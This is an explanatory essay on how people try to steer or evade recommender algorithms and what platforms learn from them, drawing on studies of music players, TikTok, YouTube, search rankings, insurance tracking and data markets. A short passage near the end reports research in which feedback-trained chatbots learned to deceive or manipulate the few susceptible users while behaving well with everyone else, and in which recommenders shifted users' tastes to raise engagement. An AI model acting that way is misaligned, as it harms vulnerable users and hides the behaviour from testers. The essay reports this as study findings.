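Cen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt their behaviour to an algorithm by building a music player and recruiting 750 people online to use it. They analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random whatever the participant did, so differences in its recommendations couldn't explain any differences between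 groups.

At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing about how it worked.

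People who were told that likes and dislikes counted used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who were told that listening time counted. (Cen and colleagues give the ratio as 1.9 in their abstract.) People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the algorithm more to learn from, and so heard less of the songs they enjoyed.

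Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains the results:

- Each participant read only one description of the study's purpose, so they couldn't easily guess that the researchers were comparing two.
- People who expected recommendations also made about seven more clicks on controls such as pause and back, which the instructions never mentioned.
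- People who had heard about listening time used likes and dislikes less than those who had heard nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes.
- Age groups responded differently. Among people who expected recommendations, the younger ones mostly skipped more, while the older ones mostly used the other controls more.

These checks are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the information about the algorithm. Telling people that an algorithm will give more weight to likes comes close to asking for likes. If people responded to that information to get better recommendations, it should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign that it did. They suggest that these people relied on habits from other music services, where they had come to believe that likes matter most. The promise may also have made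 people take the task more seriously in general.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47% of people as definitely strategic, 28% as not strategic and the rest as unclear. These figures are rough, because the 47% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question included examples that may have prompted people to recall similar behaviour.

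Participants did this for quite different reasons. One wanted to help the algorithm understand their taste, and gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another tried to confuse YouTube's algorithm so that the site wouldn't pigeonhole them, by liking videos they disliked and sometimes leaving the room while something played.

The player never adapted to anyone during the sessions, so the experiment shows that people try to steer an algorithm, but not whether they succeed. The experiment also gave participants information that real platforms rarely provide. Users of a real feed have to work out which actions affect their recommendations, and may get it wrong.

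### Why ignoring something you like can pay off

The 2023 model by Cen and colleagues shows how steering could succeed. The platform first commits to a recommendation algorithm and a list of user types, whose weights it updates after each response. The user then chooses a rule for responding to each item and sticks to it.

A strategic user works out where those weights would settle under each rule they might follow, then chooses the rule that gives them the best long-run feed after subtracting the manipulation cost. If the weights could settle in more than one place, the user plans for the worst case.

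Suppose the horror fan from the earlier example uses a service with ten horror films and ten comedies, and likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. The platform recognises the same three types as before: horror-only, comedy-only and both.

If the user clicks on everything they like, their first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type. The platform then classifies them as the type that clicks on both genres and shows equal amounts of each, so they like 60% of what they see. If they ignore every comedy, the platform classifies them as the horror-only type. Their feed becomes almost all horror, and they like about 80% of it.

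Ignoring comedies helps because this user doesn't fit any of the platform's types. Someone who liked only horror films could get the same feed by clicking on everything they liked.

### When the data mislead the platform

The platform's records now show that this user never clicks on comedies, but this is true only under the current algorithm. Suppose the platform considers a filter that hides nearly all crude or violent films, including the eight horror films the user likes and the six comedies they dislike. With the filter, the user would start clicking on comedies, the feed would fill up with the four that remain, and they would like nearly everything in it. From its records, the platform would wrongly predict that the filter would lose clicks, because it removes most of the horror and this user has never clicked on anything else.

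Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can make this kind of mistake with any division of its films into two genres of at least four films each. They also prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a platform's prediction of its own payoff can be almost as wrong as possible, even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the platform has enough user types to describe almost any behaviour. These are worst cases that depend on the user having particular tastes, so they don't show how often real platforms are misled.

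Adding user types can also backfire. Suppose the platform adds a type that matches the horror fan's selective clicking more closely than the horror-only type does, but leads to a feed they like less. Ignoring comedies would no longer get them the feed they want, so they would switch to another behaviour, which might produce fewer clicks than before.

The same problem affects the experiments that platforms use to compare algorithms. In the 2024 paper, Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and finds that people click "like" more often. Those people may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be clicking to change the feed. In the music experiment, a sentence or two of instructions changed how often people used the button, even though the songs came from the same random selection.

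A platform could try to correct its data, but people steer their feeds for many reasons, and each distorts the data differently. Cen and colleagues therefore recommend designing algorithms that users trust enough to respond to naturally.

### Why unusual tastes require exaggeration

The punk fan who marked a song they hated as liked was exaggerating their taste so that the algorithm would recognise it. Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata studied this behaviour in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023). In their model, a platform shows new users some items to learn what they like, then bases its recommendations on what they chose. They find that users exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from people with other tastes. Cen and colleagues note that this particularly affects minorities, who may have to avoid popular items they would have enjoyed.

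How common a taste is affects how confidently a service can infer it from a user's behaviour. Suppose 90% of a music service's users are pop fans, who play nine out of ten hits they are offered, and the other 10% are folk fans, who play half. The service offers each new user two hits. If someone plays one and skips the other, the chance that they are a folk fan is only 24%, because there are so many more pop fans. If the two groups were the same size, the chance would be 74%.

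A folk fan can raise the service's estimate to 74% by skipping both hits, even if they would have enjoyed one of them. But if every folk fan did this, the service would learn the pattern, and anyone who played even one hit would look like a pop fan. Folk fans would then have to give up hits just to keep getting folk music, much as the qualified borrowers have to raise their scores because the lender expects everyone to.

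### Tests on YouTube and TikTok

Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's feedback controls with more than 22,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. Disliking a video prevented only 12%, and "Not interested" only 11%. YouTube may have changed how it handles this feedback since then.

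The 2026 TikTok study by Kaplan and colleagues found a much larger effect from a similar button. The researchers recorded the data that one automated account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. This produced several accounts with identical histories, which could then behave differently. The researchers did five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

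At first, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. Between 38% and 45% of those 200 videos were on the topic. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other topics.

The researchers then had copies of the account reject the topic for another 200 videos. In ten of the 15 runs, pressing "Not Interested" reduced the topic's presence in the feed significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, skipping worked about as well. In a separate test with cooking, the button reduced the topic to roughly the level an account with no history would see. Some users may never find the button, however, because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or makes them hold down a finger on the video to reach it.

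In the final stage, some accounts started watching the topic again while others continued to reject it. In all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs, accounts that had skipped the topic and then resumed watching saw significantly more of it than those that kept skipping. This difference appeared less often among accounts that had used the button.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it doesn't necessarily mean the controls failed. An account that watches cooking videos again behaves like someone who has changed their mind. A relapse is more worrying for someone who wants to give up a topic but watches one video in a weak moment. The experiment doesn't show whether one video is enough to cause a relapse, because the accounts that relapsed had watched every video on the topic that appeared.

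The results from YouTube and TikTok are not directly comparable. Mozilla's volunteers were real people who often had years of history on YouTube and rejected videos when they chose to. The TikTok accounts had watched only a few hundred videos, had a single interest and rejected every video that matched it. A persistent user with a new account may therefore have much more success than someone who occasionally rejects a video on an old one.

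Automated accounts have other limitations. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of TikTok three years later and got substantially different results. Watching videos had the strongest effect on the feed, and the effect grew if an account watched a video for longer or more than once. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok might not have taken explicit actions into account in some of the tests. If so, such tests could underestimate how much those actions change real users' feeds. Small changes in an account's interests or behaviour also affected the results.

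People shape their feeds through what they click and skip, as well as through feedback buttons. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* reports interviews with 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They used buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to get rid of inappropriate posts and make recommendations more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they often deliberately clicked on some posts and skipped others instead. A "Not interested" button makes it easy to ask for fewer videos of one kind, but users can't use it to say what they want to see instead.

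### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want. Sizov (2026) describes one such feature, Meta's Your Algorithm, in the Ukrainian article *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*. The feature shows users a list of topics the system has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some. Instagram introduced it for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026. Facebook followed in October.

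Facebook users can also write requests in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may ask follow-up questions when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", and that recommendations update in real time.

Meta has commercial reasons to want this information. *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, from PPC Land (2026), describes a system that Meta built because watch time and likes were a poor guide to what people wanted to see. The system learns from viewers' ratings of how well a video matches their interests. In a statement on the Civic Tech Field Guide website, an Instagram representative says that giving people this kind of influence is "in our best interest as a business". This fits the 2023 model, in which the horror fan and the platform both gain from a better-targeted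 feed.

According to Trattner, Meta says that it combines users' written requests with its existing signals, which include a great deal of behaviour, so a request doesn't override everything else. When Meta (2022) described its older "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, it noted that someone might use them once a month but like or comment on posts every day.

The effect of a request may also fade over time. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Meta gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period. Social Media Today quotes a similar explanation that the older buttons changed a short video's ranking score "temporarily".

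### When requests and behaviour conflict

Trattner asks what happens when someone's instructions conflict with what they do next. The answer depends on how much weight the platform gives to each, and on how long that weight lasts. Suppose that asking for fewer cat videos takes 10 points off their ranking score, and that this penalty shrinks by a fifth each week. If the user's habit of watching cat videos to the end adds 4 points, the request outweighs the habit for the first four weeks. By the fifth, the penalty has fallen to 3.3 points and the habit wins. (These numbers are invented, and a real system would also update its estimate of the habit.)

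A time limit makes sense for a new interest because the extra weight ensures that some videos on the topic appear, and the platform can then see whether the user watches them. A time limit makes less sense for a topic that someone has asked to avoid. If the penalty fades and a few cat videos return, a user who watches them out of habit will seem to have changed their mind.

In the TikTok experiment, accounts that used "Not Interested" sent conflicting signals by watching each video on the topic before pressing the button. Their feeds mostly responded to the button rather than the watching. When the accounts later watched without pressing it, the topic came back in some runs. This suggests that on TikTok, an explicit rejection can outweigh watching while the user keeps repeating it, but may not once they stop.

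Resetting a feed doesn't settle the conflict either. Trattner explains that after a reset, Instagram personalises recommendations again based on the user's later behaviour. So someone whose habits haven't changed may end up with much the same feed. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject completely.

Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, identified nine common types of control on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026), Moy warns that "there is little understanding" of how these tools change feeds. Trattner suggests testing whether topics that users have excluded return too soon, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Researchers could do this by setting up accounts with identical histories, making a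 request on only one, and then watching the same kinds of video on both for several months.

Reliable controls could let users steer their feeds with much less effort. Someone who likes cat videos could watch one occasionally and ask the platform to show only a few. But if the platform still treats watching as a sign that they want more, and lets their request expire, they have good reason to keep skipping videos they would like to watch.

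## What happens to user agency

User agency is a person's ability to get the outcomes they want from a system through behaviour they endorse. Someone who skips every cat video to keep them out of their feed may get the feed they want but still resent that they can't watch one without being shown more. Agency therefore depends on what users can get the system to do, what the platform can get users to do, and whether users would endorse the behaviour the system learns from.

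### What users can reach

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) calls an item reachable if a user could get the system to recommend it by changing their ratings. The user might edit old ratings or choose how to rate the next few recommendations.

Many recommenders describe each film with a list of numbers and each user with a list of the same length. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Suppose it uses one number for horror and one for comedy, and has three films to choose from:

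- a horror film (4, 0)
- a comedy (0, 4)
- a horror comedy (2, 2)

For a user at (1, 0.5), the predictions are 4, 2 and 3, so the system recommends the horror film. For any user, the prediction for the horror comedy is halfway between the other two, so it can never come first. Someone who loves horror comedies has to watch one of the other films before the system will suggest the horror comedy.

A third number can solve this. If the horror comedy has a 1 for silliness and the other films have a 0, a user at (1, 1, 1) gets predictions of 4, 4 and 5.

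Dean and colleagues found the same effect of model size in models trained on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. When the models represented each film with 16 numbers, about 60% of the films passed a test of whether the system could recommend them to anyone who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The test misses some reachable films, so the true shares may be higher. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If a system never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings, and retraining may leave them unreachable.

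Larger models also take more effort to steer. To be sure of reaching everything available, a user needs control over at least as many ratings as there are numbers in each list. Dean and colleagues used the records of 100 real users to work out how much of the catalogue each could reach by rating five new films. Users could reach more of it with smaller models, and slightly more when the five films were chosen at random than when they were the system's top picks.

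Some systems choose recommendations partly at random. For these systems, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, calculate the highest probability of a given recommendation that a user could achieve through strategic behaviour. They define lift as this probability divided by the probability without strategic behaviour, so an increase from 1% to 5% is a lift of 5. In their tests on film ratings, more randomness gave users a better average chance of reaching a film but reduced lift, because users can't control the random part of the selection.

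The type of model also mattered. One system recommended films similar to those a user had already rated highly. Its next few recommendations were so alike that rating them gave users little influence. They could do more by changing old ratings. Popular films kept their advantage in this system no matter how users behaved. This was much less true of a system that used lists of numbers, whether it recommended films, musicians or news topics.

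Platforms can sometimes offer users more reach without losing accuracy. Curmei and colleagues prove that adding one suitable number to each film's list of numbers can make every film reachable without changing any current prediction, provided users can adjust enough ratings of sufficiently varied films.

These results are upper limits on users' control, because they assume that users know exactly how the model works and choose the best possible ratings. Low reachability therefore shows that users can't escape, but they may still fail to escape when reachability is high. Mozilla's volunteers on YouTube had a button for rejecting recommendations, and most of the unwanted ones still appeared.

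### What the platform can do to users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure influence in the other direction. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

performative power = the maximum, over all algorithms f the platform could use, of the average distance between z and z(f)

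Here z is a person's current behaviour and z(f) is what they would do under algorithm f. Suppose everyone on a video app watches 20 minutes of horror a day, and a new algorithm would raise this to 28 minutes for half of them and lower it to 12 for the rest. Average viewing would stay the same, but each person's viewing would change by 8 minutes, so the platform's power over horror viewing is at least 8.

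Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform with little performative power can gain little by steering people, so it may as well fit its model to what they already do. They also find that personalisation increases this power and that alternatives reduce it. If a loan is worth 10 to an applicant and another lender offers one worth 7, the applicant will spend at most 3 on satisfying the first lender's rule. In their model, competition between just two firms with identical services can reduce the power of both to zero. Social networks are rarely such close substitutes, because someone who switches loses touch with their friends unless those friends switch too.

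Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a search engine's power over clicks. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, and 85 people used it for their everyday searches. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third results cut the original top result's clicks by more than half. In searches that produced a shopping box, a result in second place below the usual advertisements and boxes got 66% fewer clicks than it did in first place with nothing above it. Feedback from an early trial gave no sign that users noticed the changes.

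Whichever result came first got the most clicks. If a search engine learned only from clicks, its data might therefore support almost any of these rankings, much as the behaviour a model has caused supports that model at a stable point. Position wasn't the only factor, though, because Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than its replacements did.

The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical, although the European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to turn such figures into an estimate of Google's power over a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If moving it down costs it an average of 53% of those clicks, Google can influence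 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its search traffic. (The two traffic shares are assumptions.)

A system can have high performative power and still leave its users with a lot of agency. For example, a music service that plays whatever its listeners request can change what each of them hears far more than a radio station can, and it also gives them far more control.

### Learning from impulses

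People can have a lot of influence over a feed and still regret how they use it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side wants a limited number of videos and gets nothing from any more. The impulsive side may keep the user watching after that point. Four numbers describe a session:

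- v is the average value of a video that the reflective side wants.
- W is the value of what the user could have done in the time it takes to watch one.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective side wants another.
- p is the probability, after each video, that the impulsive side carries straight on to the next.

The averages are then:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

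Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten videos on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos harder to resist.

| Chance that impulse carries on (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 83% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would leave the user worse off, so they never open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. The platform's viewing figures rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

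The platform could also have raised viewing to 15 videos by making videos the user wanted more of. The session would have been just as long, but the net benefit would have been 7.5 instead of 0. So even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can make them worse off if it judges happiness by viewing time. Meta's recent use of viewer surveys to rank videos is one attempt to get better evidence.

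When the cat lover swipes past a video they would enjoy, they may be acting on reflection to keep their impulses from shaping what the system learns about them.

An experiment from 2020 suggests that impulse accounts for a large part of social media use. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) used an app to measure the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. Some participants could also use the app to set daily time limits on social media and similar apps. Of this group, 89% set limits without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

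The researchers paid another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than the control group's, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

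The 31% estimate depends on the researchers' economic model, and the participants were volunteers. The researchers also guided people through setting limits, and they expect the tool alone would have had less effect. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed the size of the problem. Overuse also doesn't mean that social media harms people on balance, since people can value something and still use it too much. The issue now has legal consequences. Allcott and colleagues report that Meta and Google were found liable in March 2026 in an American case over deliberately addictive design.

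*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Those who underestimate how long they will stay on an app could keep opening it even though it leaves them worse off, whereas users in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues quit as soon as an app stops being worthwhile.

### Changing what users want

A platform could also make people easier to please by changing their tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this with three recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. One was trained to maximise engagement from each recommendation. Another used reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, to maximise engagement over the whole series. The third also planned ahead, but its training gave equal weight to how much users would have valued the same items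 with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Planning ahead, other tastes included | 5.28 | 6.21 |

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a system that planned ahead increased engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, their choices then had slightly negative value. The simulation was designed so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, so it shows what such a system could learn to do, but not how often real systems do it. Strategic behaviour may offer users little protection, because they plan according to the tastes they have at the time.

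*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language-model chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

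Averages can easily hide large effects on a small group of users. If a new algorithm changes the behaviour of 2% of users by 50 units and has no effect on the rest, the average change is 1 unit, the same as if it had changed everyone's behaviour by 1 unit. Users can't easily detect such effects by testing a chatbot either, because it will behave well with anyone who isn't susceptible. Susceptible users have the most reason to evade such a system but may be the least likely to realise it.

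### Whether successful evasion restores autonomy

Suppose someone has trained their feed to show exactly what they want. On one view, they still have less autonomy than a person who never had to, because they must treat every pause and swipe as a message to the platform and remain open to influences they don't notice. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a philosophical lecture, argues that people who design or deploy such systems exercise power over others by making their prospects better or worse. If so, those people have power over this user even when the feed works well.

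The opposing view is that a responsive system gives people control that a fixed one does not. Television viewers don't have to monitor their own behaviour, but only because nothing one viewer does will change the schedule. Curmei and colleagues think it is good that users can influence a recommender, and warn that making a system robust to strategic behaviour may reduce users' agency.

Self-monitoring does have a downside. In the music-player experiment, people who expected recommendations spent less time on each song. They did so because they had to communicate with the system through their listening, and reliable controls would remove much of that need.

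The search experiment supports the worry about covert influence, since moving a result by one place redirected many clicks without anyone seeming to notice. Some result has to come first, and people would probably favour it even if the ranking never changed, so adaptation isn't the source of this influence. But an adaptive system can also choose a different order for each person, which gives the platform more power and makes it harder for users to discover what it is doing by comparing their screens.

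Responsiveness gives users control only if they can predict the response, and the high reachability of films in a large model doesn't show that ordinary users can. Responsiveness can also reduce their control. The participants who set time limits valued a tool that didn't respond to what they wanted in the moment. Once they reached a limit, the tool blocked the app, and they usually couldn't override the block straight away. An app that opened at every tap would have been more responsive but given them less control over their evenings. User agency seems to depend most on whether a system gives priority to the choices people have thought about.

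User agency is difficult to judge when the system has helped to shape the user's choices. Someone who came to love true crime through their feed may fully endorse that taste. Carroll and colleagues would compare it with the tastes the person would have developed from random recommendations, which they accept is only a rough substitute for having no recommender. The comparison might show that the feed had changed someone, but not whether the change was unwelcome, because people are also glad to have discovered some things through a feed.

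## Why one person's hiding often fails

Most of the evasion described so far involves giving a system misleading information. People can also give it less information by refusing tracking, deleting an account or shopping without logging in. The platform then loses that person's data, but it may still learn from the refusal itself or from what other people share. Hiding can also change prices for everyone, including the people who hide.

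### What silence reveals

Suppose an insurer has four drivers whose claims will average $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year. The insurer doesn't know which driver is which, but any of them can prove their own figure by accepting a tracking device. Competition makes the insurer charge each driver what it expects them to cost.

1. If nobody accepts the device, everyone pays the average, $250. The $100 and $200 drivers can save money by accepting it.
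2. Once they do, only the $300 and $400 drivers remain untracked, so the untracked price rises to $350. The $300 driver can now save $50 by accepting the device.
3. That leaves one untracked driver. The insurer charges them $400, although they have disclosed nothing.

Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981. The $300 driver chooses the device freely but pays $50 more than when nobody had one. Peppet (2011) argues in *Unraveling Privacy* that disclosure in such cases becomes more coerced than consensual. People with clean medical records or high credit scores will want to show them, and others may then have to disclose theirs to avoid suspicion.

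Unravelling can happen without retraining, because an insurer that can work out who would accept the device can charge untracked drivers $400 from the start. But people often fail to reason this way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could disclose or withhold information and another had to respond. Many of those responding weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

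Retraining provides that feedback. An insurer that charges untracked drivers the previous year's average claim for their group will charge $250, then $350, then $400, without working out why the average keeps rising.

Price updates also make the drivers' decisions easier. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) ran an experiment in which workers could pay to reveal how productive they were. Unravelling was frequent, but less frequent than theory predicts. In a later paper, Benndorf and colleagues explain that people were less likely to reveal their productivity when the decision took more steps of reasoning. If the insurer sets its price only once, the $300 driver has to foresee what the two cheaper drivers will do, but if the insurer updates the price every year, the driver only has to notice that it has gone up.

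### What stops the unravelling

Unravelling can stop early if people dislike disclosure. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American car insurer that offered drivers possible discounts for accepting short-term monitoring, using data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), they estimated that the average customer would pay $93 to avoid monitoring, perhaps because of privacy or the effort of driving more carefully.

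If the four drivers disliked the device that much, the $100 driver would still accept it. The untracked price would then rise to $300, and the $200 driver would accept it too. But the $300 driver would save only $50 by accepting, so the last two would stay untracked and pay $350 each.

The real programme attracted safer drivers, and those who joined made 30% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. But the unmonitored group did not shrink to only the riskiest drivers. Jin and Vasserman attribute this largely to customers' reluctance to join, which also forced the insurer to offer large discounts.

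Silence also reveals less when people have different reasons for it. Suppose four more drivers, with the same expected claims as the original four, refuse tracking on principle. After the original $100 and $200 drivers accept the device, the average for the six untracked drivers is about $283. The original $300 driver now saves money by staying untracked, so the unravelling stops. The $400 drivers benefit most, while the safest principled driver pays $283, nearly three times their expected claims.

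Defaults can protect people in the same way. Suppose there are ten drivers at each level of risk, the default is no tracking, and nine in ten drivers never consider changing it. The untracked price rises only from $250 to about $255, because an untracked driver has probably left the setting alone. If the default were tracking, refusing would take a deliberate choice, and the insurer might learn much more from it.

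Hiding is most revealing when few people do it, which is a problem for some privacy tools. A website can detect details such as browser version, screen size, time zone and fonts. Together these form a browser fingerprint, which can help the site recognise a visitor who has deleted their cookies (small files sites store on a visitor's device).

Suppose 500 of a site's million visitors share the same fingerprint, and one of them installs a privacy tool that only one visitor in 100 uses. If the site can detect the tool, that person now shares a fingerprint with only about four others. The tool may block cookies but make its user easier to recognise, much as cloaking a photograph can draw attention to it. The site can do this by comparing fingerprints, without training a model. A tool can avoid the problem if it has many users and makes all their browsers look alike.

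### What other people reveal

A platform can also learn about someone from people who resemble them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) analyse a market in which a platform buys data from such people in *Too Much Data*. They measure leaked information by how much the data reduce the platform's average squared error in estimating something about a person.

Suppose the platform wants to estimate one characteristic of each of two users, Ana and Ben. The characteristic has a variance of 1, and each user's data reveal it with a random error that also has a variance of 1. If the correlation between the two users' characteristics is 0.9, the paper's formulas give these results, where 1 would mean that the platform knew Ana's characteristic exactly:

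| Who shares data | Leaked information about Ana |
|---|---|
| Only Ana | 0.50 |
| Only Ben | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.63 |

If Ben shares his data, Ana can hold back only 0.22 by refusing. She will therefore accept less than half the price she would want if Ben refused. The same is true of Ben, so the platform can buy data from both for less than it would pay for data from only one.

This can leave both users worse off. Suppose each user loses 2 in privacy for every unit of leaked information, while the platform gains only 1. The platform can offer each user just over 0.44. If both accept, each loses 1.25 in privacy, for a net loss of just under 0.81 after the payment. If Ana alone refuses, she receives nothing and still loses 0.81 because Ben's data reveal information about her.

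They would both be better off if neither sold. If each expected the other to refuse, neither would sell at that price, because a lone seller would lose privacy worth 1. But if each expects the other to sell, they both sell.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the effect of one person's data on another a data externality. They prove that the market works efficiently if the people who most value privacy have nothing in common with anyone else. It works badly if those people resemble others who don't mind sharing. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

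Data externalities can also be helpful. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) give the example of location data, which nearby drivers can use to check traffic. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells them to a producer that sets prices. Other people's data can help consumers judge how much a product is worth to them, but can also help the producer judge how much those consumers would pay.

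The intermediary in this model earns more by collecting anonymous data. Such data are worth less to the producer, but the intermediary can buy them more cheaply. As the number of similar consumers grows, each person's data make less difference to the average, and the payment to each person falls towards zero. The total paid stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows with the size of the market.

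Anonymizing other people's data doesn't help a consumer who refuses to share their own. The producer uses those data to estimate what that consumer would pay, and in the model it charges them the same price whether or not the data include names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that rules requiring consent for data collection don't prevent this kind of harm, because the people whose data the company used had consented.

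In this case, the platform has to learn from other people but not from the person who is hiding. A model trained once can make the inference, so the platform never has to observe or respond to the evasion.

### How much friends' posts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how much people's contacts reveal about them. They collected about 30.9 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often. They measured how often sequences of words recurred and used this to calculate the highest accuracy any algorithm could achieve in predicting a user's next word.

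With only the user's own earlier posts, the limit on prediction accuracy averaged about 53%. Posts from eight or nine contacts were enough to match this. Extrapolating beyond 15 contacts, the researchers estimated a limit of 60.8% from the contacts' posts alone and 64.0% from the contacts' and user's posts together. They concluded that if someone left the platform and their contacts stayed, the platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy in predicting that person.

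The 95% figure makes contacts seem more revealing than they are, because much of what anyone writes is common phrases and comments on the news. When the researchers replaced the contacts' posts with posts from strangers, the limit was 51.2%. Using the contacts' posts raised it by 9.6 percentage points, and adding the user's own posts raised it by another 3.2. By that measure, contacts provided about three-quarters of the information specific to the user, and that information would remain after the user deleted their account.

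The study measured a theoretical limit on predicting words, and a platform that can predict someone's next word can't necessarily infer their income or health. The researchers identified each user's contacts from the user's own posts, so a platform would need another way to find the contacts of someone who had never joined, though posts by that person's friends might help. Contacts who often mentioned a user tended to reveal more about that user.

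Predictions about someone who has left may also become less accurate as that person and their friends change. Retraining can keep information about the friends up to date, but without new data from the person who left, it is harder for the platform to detect when they no longer resemble those friends.

### How free anonymity can raise prices

Hiding can backfire even when it works perfectly. *Hide and seek* (Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, 2012) models a single seller that offers the same product twice and can't commit in advance to its second price. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and the seller has 100 potential buyers, who value the product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100.

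If the seller recognises past customers, many buyers wait, because buying the first time would raise the price they pay the next time (the ratchet effect). The seller does best to start at $30, and 40 people buy at that price. It then charges those 40 people $60 and everyone else $30.

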